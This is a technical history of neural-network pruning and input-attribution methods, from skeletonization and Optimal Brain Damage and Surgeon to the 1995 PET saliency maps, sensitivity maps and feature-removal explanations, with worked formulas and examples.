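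The usual squared error was a poor choice for E because its derivative contains the factor y − t, the gap between output and target, which shrinks as the network learns. Mozer and Smolensky demonstrated the problem on a network with four binary inputs, A to D, and an output that should be on when A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learns the rule about A and B, and another learns the exception. The rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 cases, yet with the squared error its estimated relevance was 0.029, compared with 0.033 for the exception unit. The network learns the exception last, so most of the remaining error lies there. With the absolute error |t − y|, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Mozer and Smolensky kept the squared error for training and ran a separate backward pass to estimate relevance.

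The squared error would fail even without an exception. Because αᵢ scales every weight that leaves unit *i*,

∂E/∂αᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ

At a minimum of E, all the derivatives on the right are zero, so the estimate is zero for every unit, even the useful ones. Using the absolute error avoids this because training did not minimise it.

Mozer and Smolensky tested the estimate on a network trained with four inputs. The first matched the output perfectly, and the others had correlations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with it. The network needed only the first input, but its weights followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and about zero. Removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others barely changed it. The estimated increases were 0.46 for the first input and about zero for the rest. The estimates identified the right input but understated the effect of removing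 it by a factor of more than ten, so they are better for ranking units than for predicting how much a removal will raise the error.

The clearest example of using pruning to understand a network comes from Mozer and Smolensky, who took a task from a psychology experiment and trained a network to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones using seven features of each train. Either of two pairs of features is enough: a long car and a triangular load, or an open car and white wheels. But six of the seven features correlate somewhat with the direction, and the trained network used nearly all of them. Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly removed the input with the lowest estimated relevance and retrained the network, until two inputs were left. In all 100 runs, those two inputs were one of the sufficient pairs. Random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time, since only two of the 21 possible pairs are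 sufficient. Other pruning procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

The remaining inputs give a readable rule, but it describes only the final network. The original network had used nearly every input, and retraining after each removal let the network rely more on the inputs that remained. Mozer and Smolensky also fixed the number of remaining inputs in advance, knowing that two would be enough. They found a simple rule sufficient for the task, not necessarily the one the original network had used.

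They also removed hidden units. On a task in which two inputs select which of four others to copy to the output, networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn in 17% of runs. Networks cut from eight hidden units to four never failed, and needed slightly less training in total. To their surprise, removing a hidden unit often did little harm even without retraining, because the network had not spread its solution over all its units.

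### Optimal Brain Damage

Mozer and Smolensky mention at the end of their paper that Yann LeCun had independently developed a similar procedure for single connections. That procedure became *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990). Here too, two groups arrived at much the same idea, but they learned of each other's work within about a year and cited each other.

Le Cun and his co-authors define the saliency of a weight as the change in training error caused by deleting it. This is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance, applied to a weight. To estimate it, they expand the error in a Taylor series around the trained weights. If each weight uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ, the error changes by

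δE = Σᵢ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the first derivative of the error with respect to uᵢ, and hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to uᵢ and uⱼ. The hᵢⱼ form the Hessian matrix.

The first sum is zero if training has reached a minimum, because if some gᵢ were not zero, a small step against it would lower the error further. Le Cun and his co-authors drop the third sum, which contains the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, because the full matrix was very hard to compute. Their network had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its Hessian had some 6.5 million entries. Dropping the third sum amounts to assuming that deleting several weights together raises the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each alone. They also neglect the higher-order terms, assuming that the error surface is close to quadratic around the minimum.

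Only the second sum is left. Deleting weight *k* changes it from uₖ to zero, so δuₖ = −uₖ, and the saliency is

sₖ = ½ hₖₖ uₖ²

Deleting a large weight can therefore raise the error less than deleting a small one, if the error surface is flat in the large weight's direction and steep in the small one's. Deleting the smallest weights first follows the order of saliency only if all the hₖₖ are equal. A backward pass much like the ordinary one computes the hₖₖ with about as much computation as the gradient. One then deletes some of the weights with the lowest saliency, retrains the network and repeats the process.

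Le Cun and his co-authors tested this on a network that read digits, mostly handwritten ones from US postcodes. It had about 100,000 connections, but many shared weights, which left 2,578 free parameters. The training set had about 9,300 digits and the test set 3,350. Deleting the least salient parameters first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest first, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The predicted rise in error agreed well with the true one for the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that the true error grew faster, partly because the neglected off-diagonal terms began to matter. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, and still do almost as well as before on both training and test digits.

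They also plotted saliency for an earlier digit-reading network with 10,000 parameters and were surprised to see that whole groups of parameters were expendable. Removing the second-to-last layer halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training digits but only 50% on the test digits, and the network misread a smaller share of the test digits. The plot had helped the designers discover that one layer was close to useless.

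### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to neglecting the Hessian's off-diagonal terms, which were large in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the one removed.

To see the difference, suppose three weights have the values 1, 1 and 0.8, and the error has a second derivative of 1 with respect to each. The first two have almost the same effect, so their mixed second derivative is 0.9, while the third doesn't interact with either. Optimal Brain Damage gives them saliencies of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.32, and deletes the third. But deleting the first weight and raising the second from 1 to 1.9 increases the error by only 0.095.

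Hassibi and Stork derive this adjustment in general. They look for the change δw in all the weights that sets weight *q* to zero and raises the error, ½ δwᵀHδw, as little as possible. The solution is

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, [H⁻¹]_qq is its *q*-th diagonal entry and H⁻¹e_q is its *q*-th column. L_q is the new saliency. If the off-diagonal terms are all zero, [H⁻¹]_qq is simply 1/h_qq and the formula reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage.

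| Weight | Value | Saliency, Optimal Brain Damage | Saliency, Optimal Brain Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Each saliency in the last column assumes that only one weight is deleted. After the first weight is deleted, the second supplies the contribution of both, and its saliency rises to 1.8. Hassibi and Stork therefore recompute the inverse after every deletion.

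They tested the three criteria on a nine-weight network trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Across different trained versions of the network, only Optimal Brain Surgeon identified a suitable weight to delete every time. In the case they show in detail, deleting the weight selected by either of the other criteria left a network that retraining could not bring back to zero error.

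On three benchmark tasks known as the MONK's problems, their method reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without loss of accuracy. The first task follows logical rules, and Hassibi and Stork point out that the pruned network is simple enough for someone to recover them. On a larger task, the pronunciation of English text, they cut a network from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. In a follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) again found that the method compared well with Optimal Brain Damage, this time on noisy classification problems, though the method's inventors made both comparisons.

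Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, requires the inverse Hessian, which has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. They could compute it in a single pass through the training data, but they still had to store it, which is feasible for a network with 5,000 weights but not for one with 60 million.

All three methods soon spread beyond their inventors. In *Skeletonization*, another page of the SNNS manual, Mache (1995) explains Mozer and Smolensky's method alongside the other two. In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) present the same method with its gating term.

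### The revival of pruning after 2015

By 2015 the main reason for pruning had changed. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, wanted to run image classifiers on phones, where fetching a weight from external memory takes about 700 times as much energy as adding two numbers. They pruned AlexNet, the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy, and the newer VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million.

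Han et al. (2015) deleted the smallest weights, a criterion that Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon had both argued against. They cited both papers and reported the claim that second derivatives choose weights more accurately, but noted that these derivatives take extra computation. They relied instead on retraining, which took 173 hours for AlexNet, compared with 75 hours for the original training. Hassibi and Stork had called it "simply wishful thinking" to expect retraining to repair many wrong deletions. Retraining did repair them in AlexNet, probably because so large a network has many ways of doing the same job. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall when a third of the connections were left. With repeated pruning and retraining, it began to fall only when about a tenth were left.

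Han and his co-authors also noticed that pruning can show what a network uses. In a small digit classifier, most of the surviving first-layer weights came from pixels in the centre of the image, where the digits are. They call this "an interesting byproduct", whereas for Mozer and Smolensky it had been one of the aims.

Dong, Chen and Pan (2017), in *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon*, return to the 1993 formula. The full Hessian for VGG-16 would have 133 million rows and columns, so they apply the formula to one layer at a time, measuring the error as the change in that layer's output. They also prove a limit on the total error that pruning all the layers can cause in the network's output. They present the method as an extension of Optimal Brain Surgeon and repeat the 1993 argument against deleting the smallest weights.

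Skeletonization fared differently. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, removed whole feature maps, a feature map being the output of one hidden unit at every position in the image. They propose a "new criterion" for choosing which to remove:

Θ = |h · ∂C/∂h|

where *h* is the activity and *C* the error. Apart from the absolute value and the choice of error function, this is Mozer and Smolensky's estimate. Molchanov and his co-authors compare it carefully with Optimal Brain Damage, and their reference list includes that paper, Optimal Brain Surgeon and a 1993 survey of pruning by Russell Reed, co-author of the textbook that explains skeletonization. It does not include Mozer and Smolensky. They add that another group had come up with a similar measure independently in the same year.

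Molchanov and his co-authors also had to deal with the vanishing first-order term. Near a minimum, the products h · ∂C/∂h average out to zero over the training examples because positive and negative values cancel, so they take the absolute value for each example before averaging. Mozer and Smolensky had earlier dealt with this problem by changing the error function, and Le Cun and his co-authors by using second derivatives. *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*, a paper on pruning networks to extract readable knowledge, gives another solution, which is to shift the weights slightly at random and average the gradient over several such points.

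In 2016, Molchanov and his co-authors added a test of the estimate on large networks. They removed each of VGG-16's 4,224 feature maps in turn, measured the change in error, and checked how well several criteria that need less computation reproduced the ranking. For a version trained to recognise 200 species of bird, the rank correlation within layers was 0.73 for their criterion, 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.27 for the size of the weights. For AlexNet on the ImageNet photographs, it was 0.58 for both their criterion and Optimal Brain Damage, and 0.57 for weight size. The first-order estimate is therefore a fair substitute for removal, but its advantage over the older criteria depends on the network and the task.

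Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017), in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, cite Mozer and Smolensky and complain that their work was "largely forgotten" while Optimal Brain Damage and its successors became the standard. They meant above all the finding that a few hidden units account for most of a network's performance. In their experiment, they ranked the 100 hidden units of a small digit classifier by the effect of removing each one, using a first-order estimate, a second-order estimate and actual removal. They then deleted units from the bottom of each list without retraining or re-ranking. Performance fell almost at once with all three rankings, including the one based on actual removal. Each deletion changes what the remaining units are worth, so a ranking that is correct for single removals is out of date after the first deletion. Mozer and Smolensky had avoided this by recomputing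 relevance after every deletion.

These papers show that researchers remembered the earlier pruning methods. The work of 2015 to 2017 names Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, discusses their formulas and in one case extends them. Later papers cite skeletonization less consistently. Han et al. and Molchanov et al. do not cite it, but *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) still lists a 1989 paper by Mozer and Smolensky on using relevance to reduce network size.

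### Pruning and the explanation of single decisions

The best-known methods for explaining image classifiers from 2009 to 2015 did not use the pruning formulas. Simonyan and colleagues used gradients without multiplying them by the pixel values, so their maps do not estimate the effect of removing pixels. Zeiler and Fergus measured that effect directly, so they did not need to estimate it.

The connection had been explicit in the early period. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, took the term "saliency" and the Taylor approximation from Optimal Brain Damage and applied them to the inputs of networks trained on brain scans. Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the 2009 paper on explaining individual decisions, also knew the mathematics of pruning at first hand, because he had written a chapter with LeCun in 1998, *Efficient BackProp*,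 which Molchanov and his co-authors cite for the computation of Optimal Brain Damage.

Researchers now use the first-order estimate on language models, where it is called attribution patching. It estimates how much an output would change if they replaced the activity of an internal part with another value, often zero. Mueller and colleagues call this change in output the part's indirect effect. Multiplying the gradient by the change in activity estimates this effect for all the parts at once. If the replacement value is zero, this is Mozer and Smolensky's calculation with a different quantity in place of the error.

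## The saliency map proposed for brain scans in 1995

In late 1995, at a conference in Perth, Mørch and colleagues proposed "the saliency map" as a new method for understanding neural networks. They were engineers, physicists and brain-imaging researchers in Denmark and Minneapolis, and they wanted to know which parts of the brain a network relied on when processing a scan. Researchers usually credit saliency maps to 2013 work by Simonyan and his co-authors, as *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* (2020) does. The 1995 and 2013 maps share a name and a similar purpose, but they show different quantities.

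### Training a network on 64 scans

The scans came from positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure activity throughout the brain. A PET scan is a block of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. In the first of two experiments, eight people moved their eyes rapidly from point to point at eight frequencies, with one scan per person at each frequency. The researchers masked out all but 34,863 of the 786,432 voxels (128 × 128 × 48) in each of the 64 scans. The network had to predict the frequency of the eye movements from the scan.

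A hidden unit connected to every voxel would have 34,863 weights, and 64 examples cannot determine that many. Researchers usually reduced the data by hand, using what they already knew about the brain. Mørch and colleagues used linear algebra instead. *Nonlinear versus Linear Models in Functional Neuroimaging* (Mørch, Hansen and colleagues, 1997), a later paper by the group, illustrates the idea with two observations in three-dimensional space. They span a plane, and the data contain no information about the direction perpendicular to it. Similarly, 64 scans span a space of at most 63 dimensions once one subtracts the average scan from each. The group called this the signal space.

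Principal component analysis supplies the axes of that space. Each axis is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, bₖ, and the number vₖ = bₖᵀx gives the strength of that pattern in a scan *x*. The network takes these numbers as its inputs:

y = Σₐ Wₐ tanh(Σₖ wₐₖ vₖ)

where *a* runs over the hidden units. Each hidden unit now needs at most 63 input weights. The projection loses no information, because one can rebuild every training scan exactly from its 63 numbers. It doesn't restrict training either. Backpropagation changes a hidden unit's weights by adding multiples of the training scans, so weights that start in the signal space never leave it.

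### Removing one voxel

Mørch and colleagues define the saliency of a voxel as the change in the training error when one removes it. Removing voxel *i* means setting the *i*-th entry of every pattern bₖ to zero. Since all values are differences from the average scan, this amounts to giving the voxel its average value in every scan. The network should then adapt to the loss, so strictly

sᵢ = E(retrained network without voxel *i*) − E(original network)

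Ideally, *E* would be the error on new scans, but an estimate of that error from so little data would be inaccurate. Mørch and colleagues considered the training error good enough for comparing voxels.

They note that in ordinary networks, which have fewer inputs than examples, the quantity resembles a sensitivity measure that Utans and Moody used in 1991 to predict bond ratings, and a 1994 method called Optimal Cell Damage. Removing one input from such a network can change the best values of the weights considerably, so retraining is essential.

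With 34,863 voxels, however, it would mean training 34,863 new networks. Mørch and colleagues avoid this by expanding the error in a Taylor series, in both the pattern entries and the weights. They then neglect every term that contains a change in the weights. Their argument is that neighbouring voxels carry much the same signal, so the best weights hardly move when one voxel disappears, and the more voxels there are, the less they move. This leaves a first-order and a second-order term in the removed entries. With E = ½ Σₙ (yₙ − tₙ)², where *n* runs over the scans and *t* is the correct answer, the first-order term works out as

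sᵢ ≈ Σₙ (tₙ − yₙ) · xᵢ(n) · ∂yₙ/∂xᵢ

Removing the voxel lowers the output for scan *n* by roughly xᵢ(n) · ∂yₙ/∂xᵢ. This increases the error if the output was too low and reduces it if the output was too high. The formula is gradient times input, weighted by the network's remaining error on each scan.

### Why the first-order term remains

Optimal Brain Damage drops the first-order term because it is zero at a minimum of the error. The term would also be zero here if the network used all the patterns. But researchers often prune such a network before computing the map, to keep the network from fitting noise. Pruning fixes some weights at zero even where changing them would reduce the error. The error's derivatives with respect to the remaining weights are zero, but those with respect to the voxels generally are not, because each voxel is also part of the patterns that the network no longer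 uses.

Saliencies can be negative. Removing a voxel distorts the patterns slightly, which can reintroduce some of the variation that pruning had excluded, and the network may then fit the training scans better. Mørch and colleagues treat negative saliencies as zero.

A small linear model shows how this can affect the map. Its inputs are two voxels, the four scans have the values (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the correct answer is 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. If pruning has left only the pattern in which both voxels rise together, the model's best fit is y = x₁ + x₂, with an error of 0.08.

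| Voxel removed | First-order term | Second-order term | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| x₂ | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

Suppose each voxel is replaced with a region of 1,000 voxels that always have the same value, each with a thousandth of the original weight. Removing a single voxel then gives a first-order term a thousand times smaller than before and a second-order term a million times smaller. A voxel in the first region has a saliency of +0.000401, and one in the second has −0.000399, which counts as zero. The second region therefore disappears from the map, although removing all of it would raise the error from 0.08 to 0.68.

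The two first-order terms cancel because reducing all voxel values by the same small percentage has the same effect as reducing all the first-layer weights by that percentage, and at a minimum of the error this changes nothing to first order. So if training has minimised *E* in the remaining weights, the first-order saliencies of all the voxels add up to zero, and some can be positive only if others are negative. Mørch and colleagues do not report how many voxels had negative saliency values in their experiments.

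### Eye movements and finger movements

In the eye-movement experiment, the largest cluster of salient voxels lay in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. This agreed with the results of two established statistical methods on the same data, statistical parametric mapping and the scaled subprofile model. In the second experiment, eight people again had eight scans each, four at rest and four while they touched their thumb with each finger in turn. The network classified each scan as rest or movement, and the map highlighted the primary sensorimotor cortex.

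Neuroscientists would have expected both regions to appear, so the map is probably not meaningless. The results are weaker evidence that it correctly shows what the network uses. A statistical map shows where activity changes with the task, but a network may not use part of such a region if the rest carries the same information.

Mørch and colleagues also tested the approximation. For three horizontal slices of the brain, 17 mm apart, they computed the actual change in error for each voxel and compared it with the two estimates. All three sets of images looked almost the same, and the second-order term made no visible difference. They then took a single slice, reduced its resolution in steps to make nine data sets of different sizes, and repeated the whole modelling procedure on each. The errors of both estimates fell as the number of voxels grew, and with many voxels the first-order term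 alone was enough. This is because, as in the example with 1,000 voxels per region, removing one voxel out of many is such a small change that a straight line describes it well.

However, the actual changes in this test were measured by removing voxels without retraining the network. The test therefore supports neglecting the higher-order terms, but it doesn't show that retraining can be neglected too. Mørch and colleagues' only argument for that is the one about neighbouring voxels.

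### Second thoughts in 1998

Mørch (1998) derived the map again in a doctoral thesis, *A Multivariate Approach to Functional Neuro Modeling*, and then raised doubts about it. If only a few voxels carry any signal and each correlates perfectly with the task, the others can replace any one that is missing, so the training error stays the same and the map is blank. This objection applies to the strict definition, in which the network retrains. The approximate map need not be blank, because it doesn't let the other voxels compensate, but if it isn't blank, it is a poor estimate of the strictly defined saliency.

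For lack of a better tool, Mørch still computed the map for an eye-movement network pruned to five parameters. The visual cortex stood out, much as it did in a linear model, but Mørch advised against interpreting the map in detail because of its "debatable value" for visualisation.

It was also unclear whether such small data sets justified a neural network. A linear model has one weight per voxel, which researchers can display directly as a picture of the brain, so the saliency map was useful mainly if a nonlinear network predicted better. In 1997, Mørch and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear models on PET scans of 30 people doing the finger task. The linear classifier made fewer mistakes with small training sets, and the network overtook it at around 60 scans, about as many as the 1995 experiments had in total. On the eye-movement data in the 1998 thesis, the two performed almost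 equally well at practically every training set size.

### From saliency maps to sensitivity maps

At the Technical University of Denmark, a master's thesis on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), *Visualization and Analysis of 3D Functional Brain Images* (1996), had taken up the saliency map. By 2002 members of the group were using a different quantity. Kjems, Hansen and colleagues (2002), in *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments*, presented the "sensitivity map" as a general way to obtain brain maps from statistical models. For each class *c*, it averages over the scans in that class

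(∂ log p(c|x) / ∂xᵢ)²

where p(c|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the class. The results are then averages over the classes. This map removes nothing and requires no retraining. Apart from the logarithm and the missing square root, it closely resembles Zurada's root mean square sensitivity of 1994.

*Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps* (Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues, 2010) applied the idea to kernel methods such as the support vector machine. Its version for logistic regression weights each scan in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a class. A scan with p = 0.5 therefore counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99, and the map depends mostly on the scans the classifier is least certain about.

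They trained several classifiers to tell from fMRI scans whether people were tapping the fingers of their left or right hand. The support vector machine was right in 99.1% of cases and the relevance vector machine, which bases its decisions on far fewer training examples, in 98.0%. High accuracy did not guarantee a stable map, since the reproducibility of the maps was 0.86 for the support vector machine but 0.44 for the relevance vector machine. The journal article of the same title (2011) extended the method to another classifier, the kernel Fisher discriminant, and recommended it as versatile and quick to compute.

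Squaring the derivatives discards their sign, but averaging them with their signs lets positive and negative values cancel out. In *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging* (2012), Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues constructed a case where cancellation is likely. Six people saw a flickering checkerboard on the left half of a screen, on the right half, on both or on neither. The classifier had to separate scans taken when one half of the screen was active from scans taken when both or neither were. More activity on the left should make "one half" more likely if neither half is active, but less likely if both are. The researchers therefore clustered scans with similar activity and derivatives, and computed one signed map for each cluster.

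Rasmussen and his co-authors credit Zurada's papers of 1994 and 1997 and the sensitivity map of 2002 as earlier work. They also discuss the local explanations of Baehrens and his co-authors, but not the 1995 saliency map. The omission makes sense technically, because their method descends from sensitivity analysis, not from removal. Hansen had helped to invent the saliency map, but even *Multivariate strategies in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Hansen, 2006) cites the group's 1995 work only as an early example of predicting mental states from scans.

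### The maps of 1995 and 2013

| | Mørch and colleagues, 1995 | Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | Removal of a voxel | Very small change to a pixel |
| What the change affects | Training error | Score of one class |
| Data behind one map | All training scans | One photograph |
| Needs the correct answers | Yes | No |

Both calculations use the input gradient, but the 1995 formula multiplies it by the voxel's value and by the network's remaining error, so a scan that the network predicts perfectly adds nothing to the first-order term. Simonyan and his co-authors use the gradient alone, whether the network is right or wrong. In the example with two regions, the gradient is the same for every voxel, so a gradient map would show both regions equally bright, while the 1995 map would show only the first.

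The 1995 map is a global ranking of voxels. It cannot explain the network's output for a new patient's scan, because it is averaged over the training set and computing it requires the correct answer for each scan.

"Saliency" had entered the field by several routes, so the shared name is not evidence that one group drew on the other. In 1990, Le Cun and his co-authors used the word in pruning and Ruck and his co-authors in ranking inputs, with different meanings. Mørch and colleagues took it from Le Cun and did not cite Ruck's paper. Koch and Ullman had used the phrase "saliency map" in 1985, in a model of visual attention. Their map was not meant to explain a classifier, but to show the places in a scene that stand out from their surroundings and are likely to attract the eye.

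Simonyan and his co-authors do not cite the 1995 paper. Neither does *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which compares the 2013 map with two other ways of highlighting important pixels. It does cite two papers on visual attention by Itti and Koch, and the 2012 paper by Rasmussen and his co-authors, including Hansen and Strother, two of the inventors of the 1995 map. The Simonyan and Samek papers are two of the most likely places for a citation, but another deep learning paper could have cited the map by 2015.

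## Removing part of the input: from variable deletion to occlusion

Mørch and colleagues estimated the effect of removing a voxel because they had too many voxels to test each one. With only ten inputs, one can measure the effect directly by removing each input in turn and running the network again. But the network still takes ten numbers, so another value has to replace the missing one. Researchers have tried several substitutes since the early 1990s, and the choice can determine whether an input looks essential or useless.

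### Replacing an input by its average

Moody and Utans (1992), in *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, used the average. Their network predicted the credit ratings that Standard & Poor's gives to corporate bonds, using ten financial ratios of the issuing firm. The agency's exact method was unknown, so nobody could say in advance which ratios mattered. Moody and Utans had data on only 196 firms. They defined the sensitivity of the network to input *i* as

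Sᵢ = E(every xᵢ replaced by the mean of xᵢ) − E(original data)

where *E* is the average squared error on the training data. The weights stay as they are.

In a later chapter, *Prediction Risk and Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, Moody (1994) explains why zero would be a poor substitute for an input's value. Each hidden unit adds a constant to its weighted sum, and training adjusts that constant to the usual values of the inputs. Suppose an input is always close to 0.8 and has a weight of 5. It then adds about 4 to the sum for every firm, and the constant compensates for this. Setting the input to zero lowers the sum by about 4 and may disrupt the whole network, even if the small differences between firms carry no information. Replacing the input with its mean removes only those differences. If the inputs already have a mean of zero, the two substitutes are the same.

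The bond network had three hidden units and 37 weights. Moody and Utans deleted inputs in order of increasing sensitivity and judged each smaller network by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the firms, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth had been the test set. The error was lowest after two inputs were deleted. Separately, Optimal Brain Damage selected nine weights for deletion, five of which belonged to those two inputs. Deleting everything either method selected left 27 weights and reduced the cross-validation error from 1.807 to 1.697 rating steps. The share of firms within two steps of the correct rating rose from 84.7% to 87.2%.

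This gain is modest, and part of it comes from pruning weights. It is probably also slightly overstated, because Moody and Utans had used the cross-validation error to decide how much to delete. Still, the network predicted no worse after losing over a quarter of its weights.

For networks with many inputs, Moody suggests an approximation that multiplies the derivative of the error with respect to the input by the distance from the input's value to its mean. For inputs with a mean of zero, this is, up to a constant factor, the first-order term that Mørch and colleagues used for voxels a year later.

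Replacing an input by its mean can hide a large contribution to the output in a single case. Suppose the network is again y = tanh(3x₁) + 0.5x₂, with nine examples at (2, 1) and one at (0, 1). The mean of x₁ is 1.8. At (2, 1), replacing x₁ by 1.8 changes y by only 0.00003, whereas replacing it by zero lowers y by 1.00. Replacing x₂ by its mean changes nothing, because x₂ is always 1. The method measures how much the output depends on an input's difference from its mean, so an input that contributes the same large amount in every case scores zero. That is appropriate for choosing variables, but odd when the aim is to explain where an output came from.

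Moody also concedes that the method ignores correlations between inputs. If two ratios carry the same information, the measure scores each as though the other could vary independently. The proposed remedy was to transform the inputs into uncorrelated combinations and prune those, but this no longer ranks the original variables.

### Leaving out evidence in expert systems

Researchers on expert systems could leave out an input without substituting an artificial value for it. They used Bayesian belief networks, which contain explicit probabilities linking diseases and symptoms and can draw conclusions from any subset of findings. If nobody has measured a patient's blood pressure, the calculation averages over the possible blood pressures, weighting each by its probability given everything else known about the patient.

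Suermondt's program INSITE, described in a 1992 Stanford dissertation, used this to explain individual conclusions. It scored each finding by its "cost of omission". As Lacave and Díez (2002) report in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, Suermondt compared several ways of measuring that cost and settled on cross-entropy:

H(Eᵢ) = Σⱼ P(dⱼ | E) · log [ P(dⱼ | E) / P(dⱼ | E without Eᵢ) ]

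Here *E* is the set of findings, Eᵢ is the one left out, and the dⱼ are the possible states of the variable, such as "disease present" and "disease absent". Suppose the probability of disease is 0.9 with all the findings. If it falls to 0.6 without the first finding, the cost of omission is 0.23 (with natural logarithms). If it falls only to 0.85 without the second, the cost is 0.01. The cost is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a finding makes the disease more or less likely. INSITE determined this separately.

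Unlike most of the methods in this history, INSITE was tested with its intended users. In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, Suermondt and Cooper (1992) gave ten anaesthesia cases to six residents and seven medical students. For each case, participants wrote down a diagnosis, consulted a 37-variable belief network, and then wrote down a diagnosis again. In half of the 130 assessments, they also saw INSITE's explanations. They added a new wrong diagnosis in seven of the 65 assessments without explanations and in one of the 65 with them. They also complained more often that the belief network was too simple when they saw explanations (24 assessments against 14), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

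The belief network diagnosed all ten cases correctly, so agreeing with the computer was always right. Suermondt and Cooper say they don't know whether the explanations would expose a wrong conclusion or make people more confident in it. INSITE also displayed the chains of reasoning from finding to conclusion, and the study can't separate their effect from that of the omission scores.

Removal also required a lot of computation. Lacave and Díez say INSITE's main shortcoming is that its computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Jensen's *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (1995) offered a partial remedy, a way of organising the calculation to quickly find how retracting or changing a finding affects a hypothesis.

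### Single decisions of neural networks

A neural network stores no probabilities for its inputs, so it can't average over a missing one. Féraud and Clérot (2002) avoided this problem by varying an input instead of removing it. Baehrens and colleagues describe the method as moving one input through a chosen interval, with the others fixed, and recording how much the output changes for a cluster of similar cases. Lemaire and Féraud (2007) did much the same for one case at a time. This approach works despite saturation if the interval is wide enough, but the analyst must choose the interval, and varying one input at a time can't show the combined effect of two inputs.

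Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) returned to removing features. They compared a model's prediction for one case with the prediction it would make without the value of a certain feature. Their strict way to obtain the second prediction was to train a new model without that feature. Since this requires a new model for every feature, they also proposed a shortcut in which the original model is run with every possible value of the feature and the predictions are averaged, weighted by how common each value is.

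They considered three ways of comparing the two predictions: the difference in probability, in log probability, and in log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)]. The choice matters when the model is nearly certain. If removing one feature lowers a probability from 0.999 to 0.99, and removing another lowers a probability from 0.55 to 0.50, the second is more important by the first two measures. In log-odds (base 2), the first scores 3.3 and the second 0.3, because a small change in a probability near 0 or 1 produces a large change in log-odds.

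Removing one feature at a time can miss every feature that matters. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both are 1. Removing either input leaves the output at 1 because of the other, so neither appears to matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2008) therefore proposed comparing predictions for every possible subset of the features. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other, the average output with both inputs unknown is 0.75. Knowing both raises it by 0.25, and by symmetry each input is credited with half of that increase. But the number of subsets grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten features to over a billion for thirty.

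The gradient that Baehrens and colleagues use vanishes on plateaus. They suggest extending Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's approach as a possible solution, but expect this to need a lot of computation.

### Five substitutes, three answers

The differences between the substitutes are easiest to see when two inputs are always equal. Suppose half of the examples are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and the network has learned to copy the first input, y = x₁. The output to explain is 1, for the input (1, 1). The table shows what happens when x₁ is removed.

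| What stands in for x₁ | New output | Fall in *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| The mean, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over all values of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Values that are probable given x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A new network trained without x₁ | 1 | 0 |

The second and third rows match only because this network is linear. With a curved response they generally differ.

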